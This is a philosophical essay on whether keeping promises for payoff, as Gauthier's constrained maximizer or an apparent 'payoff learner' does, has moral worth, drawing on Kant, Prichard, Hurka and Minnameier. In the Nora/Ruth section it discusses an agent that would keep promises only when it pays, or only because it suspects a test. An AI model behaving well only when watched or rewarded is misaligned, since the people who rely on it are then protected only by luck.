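Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. Customers get honest service, but Kant doesn't conclude that the merchant acts from honesty, since his business requires fixed prices anyway. Kant then considers someone in trouble who is tempted to make a promise he doesn't intend to keep, but who might decide against it because losing people's trust could harm him more than his present trouble. He has to work out the consequences to reach that decision, while a person who is truthful from duty needs to know only that the promise would be false.

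Kant objects to self-interest partly because it is unreliable. He calls good conduct without a moral motive "contingent and precarious", because non-moral motives will also produce wrong acts. But he would object to self-interest even if it always led to good conduct, since he thinks an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. A man who helps others because he enjoys their happiness deserves praise, Kant says, but his act gains moral worth only if grief deadens his sympathy and he still helps from duty. By this standard, a learner that helped its partners because it had come to love them would act without moral worth, as would one that cared only about its payoff.

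Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, accepts more motives as good, including gratitude, affection and public spirit. He objects to asking why we should do our duty. Suppose someone asks why she should keep a promise when she expects to lose by it, and a philosopher proves that keeping it will make her happier. Prichard says the proof might make her *want* to keep the promise, but it wouldn't show that she *ought* to. In his view, once she understands what she promised and to whom, she needs no further reason to keep it.

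*Underivative Duty* (Hurka 2010) explains why Prichard thought self-interested justifications destroy the duties they are supposed to support. If someone ought to keep a promise only because it benefits her, her real duty is to benefit herself. Hurka defends the more modest claim that the duty survives but the explanation of it is wrong. He makes the same complaint about Aristotle, who on the usual reading thinks we should relieve other people's pain because acting virtuously makes our own lives better. Aristotle also says that it may be nobler to let a friend do a noble act than to do it oneself, and Hurka imagines two friends who follow this view beside a drowning man, each insisting that the other save him.

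### The objection applied to Gauthier

Suppose Laura robs a sleeping traveller and nobody finds out. On Gauthier's theory, this is wrong because rational people bargaining over how to live together would have forbidden it, and because Laura does better overall if she is disposed to keep to such terms. The traveller's loss matters only because he would have insisted on those terms. Laura's mistake is therefore much like failing to save for retirement, which people don't usually regard as a crime. Under the theory, what she owes others depends on what they can offer her, so she could even owe restraint to a company that feels nothing.

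The bargain never took place. Gauthier replied in "Twenty-Five On" that following the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That gives someone who values voluntary association a good reason to follow the terms, but a maximizer need not value it.

These objections are less damaging if all reasons depend on what a person cares about. In that case, nobody can show a complete egoist that the traveller's suffering is a reason for her to leave him alone, and Gauthier at least looks for another reason that she could accept. Under his theory, people who care about the traveller can still act on that concern. And morality often does feel the way it would to Gauthier's maximizer, like a burden that people accept because they want to live among others who accept it.

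Gauthier also expected people who benefit from fair cooperation to start caring about those they cooperate with. This seems plausible for humans, who form attachments easily, but is much less plausible for a payoff learner, since nothing in its updates would make it value a partner for the partner's own sake.

### Does it matter where a motive came from?

Children also learn to keep promises through praise and blame. If Laura now keeps her promise because Claudia is relying on her, her parents' praise explains how she came to care about that, but it isn't her reason for acting. Prichard compares recognizing an obligation to recognizing a mathematical truth, and a child who learned her multiplication tables to earn sweets can still see that seven times five is thirty-five.

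This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a selfish origin disqualifies a motive. Kant and Prichard object to self-interest as the reason for an act or a duty, but the payoffs that shaped a learner need not be her reason for acting now or the basis of her duty. Whether her motive is moral depends on which features of a situation move her now. For Prichard, the relevant features are what her act would bring about and how she is related to the people it affects, for instance whether she made them a promise or owes them for a kindness.

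The reply helps only a learner that has internalized the rule. A payoff learner can notice that it has made a promise and treat this only as a sign that keeping the promise will increase its payoff. Gauthier's constrained maximizer is harder to classify. She doesn't check her payoff each time she keeps a promise, but her reason for being disposed to keep promises is still that it benefits her.

A motive that grew out of self-interest might also be too narrow. Hooker (1986) argues in *Why Should I Be Moral?* that it is in a person's interest to have benevolent concern for only a fairly small number of others, and that being moral involves more. Laura might come to care sincerely about her regular partners and still feel nothing for a stranger.

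Prichard himself limits the objection. He says that if we pay our bills only because we fear the county court, we have still done what we ought, though not *as* we ought. So a learner that keeps its promises for the payoff does the right thing, and the people it deals with get what it owes them.

### Is mutual advantage the only reason everyone has?

Contractarians, who base morality on terms that people would have reason to agree to, can also question whether a better reason is available. The philosopher Jan Narveson holds that mutual advantage is the only reason available to everyone. People disagree about God and the good life, and some care only about themselves. But everyone has interests that other people can help or harm, so each person has a reason to accept a rule that benefits everyone.

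On Hurka's reading of Prichard, the view that we have reason to do only what satisfies our own desires is itself a claim about what we ought to do, and it needs support like any other. Hurka imagines a man who wants above all to be rich, and who could best achieve this by killing his cousin for her inheritance. Most people are more certain that he ought not to kill her than of any principle that he ought to satisfy his desires.

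This may be enough to justify the rest of us in condemning him, but it won't necessarily motivate him, and Narveson wants a reason that could. But mutual advantage won't motivate everyone either, since it gives no reason for restraint to someone powerful enough to take what she wants, or to the only person willing to cooperate in a group of cheats.

Even if Narveson is right, people could accept a rule for one reason and follow it for another. A parliament might ban assault because the ban benefits everyone, while most citizens refrain because they don't want to hurt anyone.

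### Two promise-keepers

Nora keeps her promises because doing so gives her a higher payoff, and Ruth keeps hers for the sake of the people she made them to. Each has kept a thousand promises, and every time, keeping the promise had a higher payoff than breaking it and was also what the other person wanted, so nobody can tell Nora and Ruth apart by their records. The table shows what each would do if the option with the higher payoff were not the one the other person wanted.

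| | The other person wants the promise kept | The other person would rather drop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping it pays more** | Both keep it | Nora keeps it, Ruth doesn't |
| **Breaking it pays more** | Ruth keeps it, Nora breaks it | Neither keeps it |

All thousand promises belong in the top left cell. A person who kept promises purely from habit would also keep them in the bottom left cell, where nobody is watching and breaking the promise pays, so passing that obvious test would not show that a constraint is moral.

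The habit can show up in the top right cell. Suppose Nora and Ruth have each publicly promised to sing at Claudia's party, and Claudia privately tells them that she would rather they didn't. Singing would impress the guests and bring in paid work. Ruth stays quiet. Nora sings, which is what someone would do if they kept promises without thinking about what the promises were for.

Hurka's criticism of Aristotle suggests another test. He says that a virtuous person will be about as pleased when a doctor relieves someone's pain as when she relieves it herself. If Ruth has promised to drive Claudia to hospital and a neighbour gets there first, Ruth should be glad that Claudia is safe, while Nora, in the same position, will regret losing the credit.

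A single result wouldn't settle whether a constraint is moral. Nora might keep an unprofitable promise because she suspects a test. Ruth might break a trivial promise that had become ruinous to keep, which could be morally acceptable. Hurka thinks morality permits people to give their own interests some extra weight, so a person may choose 9 units of pleasure for herself over 10 for others, though not over 1,000. The table also can't show whether Ruth acts from affection or from duty, which matters to Kant. One could test this by seeing whether she keeps a promise to someone she dislikes.

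These cases may never arise, but the two women still differ, because Nora *would* break a promise if breaking it benefited her, and the people who rely on her have been lucky that it never did.

It's harder to say how Nora and Ruth differ if no change in their circumstances could make them act differently from each other. Suppose Nora is convinced that a god will reward her whenever she does what the other person wants, and that the reward will exceed anything she could gain by cheating. She will then act as Ruth does in all four cells of the table. But she still does it for the reward, and she would behave differently if she lost her faith. To tell her from Ruth, one would have to change her beliefs instead of her situation.

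If even that made no difference, and Nora had the same thoughts and feelings as Ruth, saying that she acted for the payoff would no longer mean anything. If her payoff now consisted in other people getting what she promised them, she would be like the agent with new preferences in MacIntosh's solution, and the same description would fit Ruth, so there would be no moral difference between them.

### Should the argument begin with selfish people?

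*Rationality and Affectivity* (Thomas 1988) questions the method of starting from perfectly selfish agents. Philosophers who use this method argue that if even such agents have reason to accept moral constraints, then people with affections, who are less selfish, must have reason to accept them too. They introduce affection only at the end, as something that makes the constraints easier to bear.

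An argument that selfish people should choose constraint can fail for affectionate people. In Gauthier's calculation, with half the population constrained, *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the original payoffs give Laura an expected 1.3 points as a constrained maximizer and 1.2 as a straightforward one. If she were completely selfish, she would therefore choose constraint. But if cheating would also get her medicine for her brother, which is worth 2 more points to her because she loves him, then cheating a cooperator is worth 5 points. She now expects 1.4 points as a straightforward maximizer, so she would no longer choose constraint.

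Thomas also suggests that a population of people with no concern for one another would be unstable. In an example he takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, animals compete for food or territory. Hawks fight until they win or are badly injured, and doves always retreat. If the prize is worth 20 points and an injury subtracts 40, two evenly matched hawks average −10 each, while a dove that meets a hawk gets 0. A lone dove among hawks does better than the hawks, so doves spread. Thomas thinks altruists might spread among selfish people in the same way, at least up to a point.

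The comparison is weak. A selfish animal surrounded by hawks would also do best to retreat, whereas a lone altruist in the prisoner's dilemma does worse than the defectors around her.

Hurka goes further than Thomas. He claims, without arguing the point in detail, that influential theories by R. M. Hare, John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard all begin with an essentially self-concerned agent, and that no theory with this starting point can explain moral duties correctly. Even if he is right, we can still ask what a selfish agent could learn. The answer would explain how such an agent might come to keep promises, without implying that its payoffs make promises binding.

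### Moral principles as institutions

Minnameier (2025), in *The Economics of Morality and The Fabric of Social Sciences*, gives self-interest a more legitimate role in morality. He treats moral principles as institutions, meaning shared rules that turn a conflict into a game where cooperating is each player's best reply if the others cooperate. In his first example, the hawk-dove game, players adopt the rule "fight if you got there first, otherwise retreat", and each is equally likely to arrive first. Two players who follow the rule average 10 each. A player who always fights or always retreats averages 5 against someone who follows it, so even a selfish player does best to follow the rule and thereby respect property.

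Minnameier adapts the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, arranging nine principles in three stages. Each stage has its own rewards and punishments, and each new principle addresses a problem that remains after the previous one is adopted. For example, once people respect property, one person may have what another lacks, so they need a rule about sharing. Equal shares are then unfair to people with greater needs, so they also need a rule about care.

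| Stage | What people give or withhold | Principles, from simplest to most complex |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Sympathy | Respecting possession; sharing and taking turns; care according to need and merit |
| **2** | Respect | Letting others pursue their interests; keeping mutual promises; the Golden Rule |
| **3** | Good reputation | Duties of one's role in a group; cultural norms of decency; law |

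In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players might promise to cooperate. A player who cheated would then lose the other's respect, and if both cared enough about that sanction, both would do best to keep their word. If they can't communicate or impose any sanction, Minnameier thinks that the appropriate principle is "every man for himself" and that neither does wrong by defecting.

The reward for good behavior can be approval instead of money. Minnameier describes a trust game in which he and a colleague let players rate how fairly their partners had behaved. The players were anonymous and changed partners after each of ten rounds, so a bad rating couldn't reduce anyone's earnings. Trust and trustworthiness still rose substantially. These players seem to have cared about a stranger's approval, which is a third motive besides Nora's and Ruth's. Someone who cared only about approval would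 still break a promise if nobody could find out.

A payoff learner could follow all nine principles wherever the sanctions worked and mattered to it. Minnameier thinks morality involves more than this. He separates instrumental reasoning about what rules would solve a conflict from ethical reasoning about what is just from an impartial point of view. A rule that benefits everyone involved can still be unjust.

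People behave very differently when they can't be sanctioned. Minnameier reports that 70 per cent or more usually fail to do what seems morally right in dictator games and similar experiments where nobody can hold them to account. In one study, participants could privately flip a coin to decide who got the better of two tasks, and 90 per cent of those who flipped it said they had won. If the coins were fair, about four in five of those who lost must have ignored or misreported the result. Minnameier doesn't call this immoral, because he thinks a principle can't work as an institution without its sanctions.

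He says that people who still give money when nobody can hold them accountable do so for "strictly normative reasons". They look more like Ruth than Nora, but some may be giving from habit, as Peysakhovich and Rand's players may have done. To rule out habit, researchers would need to test a case in which the usual generous act no longer helped the recipient and see who stopped.
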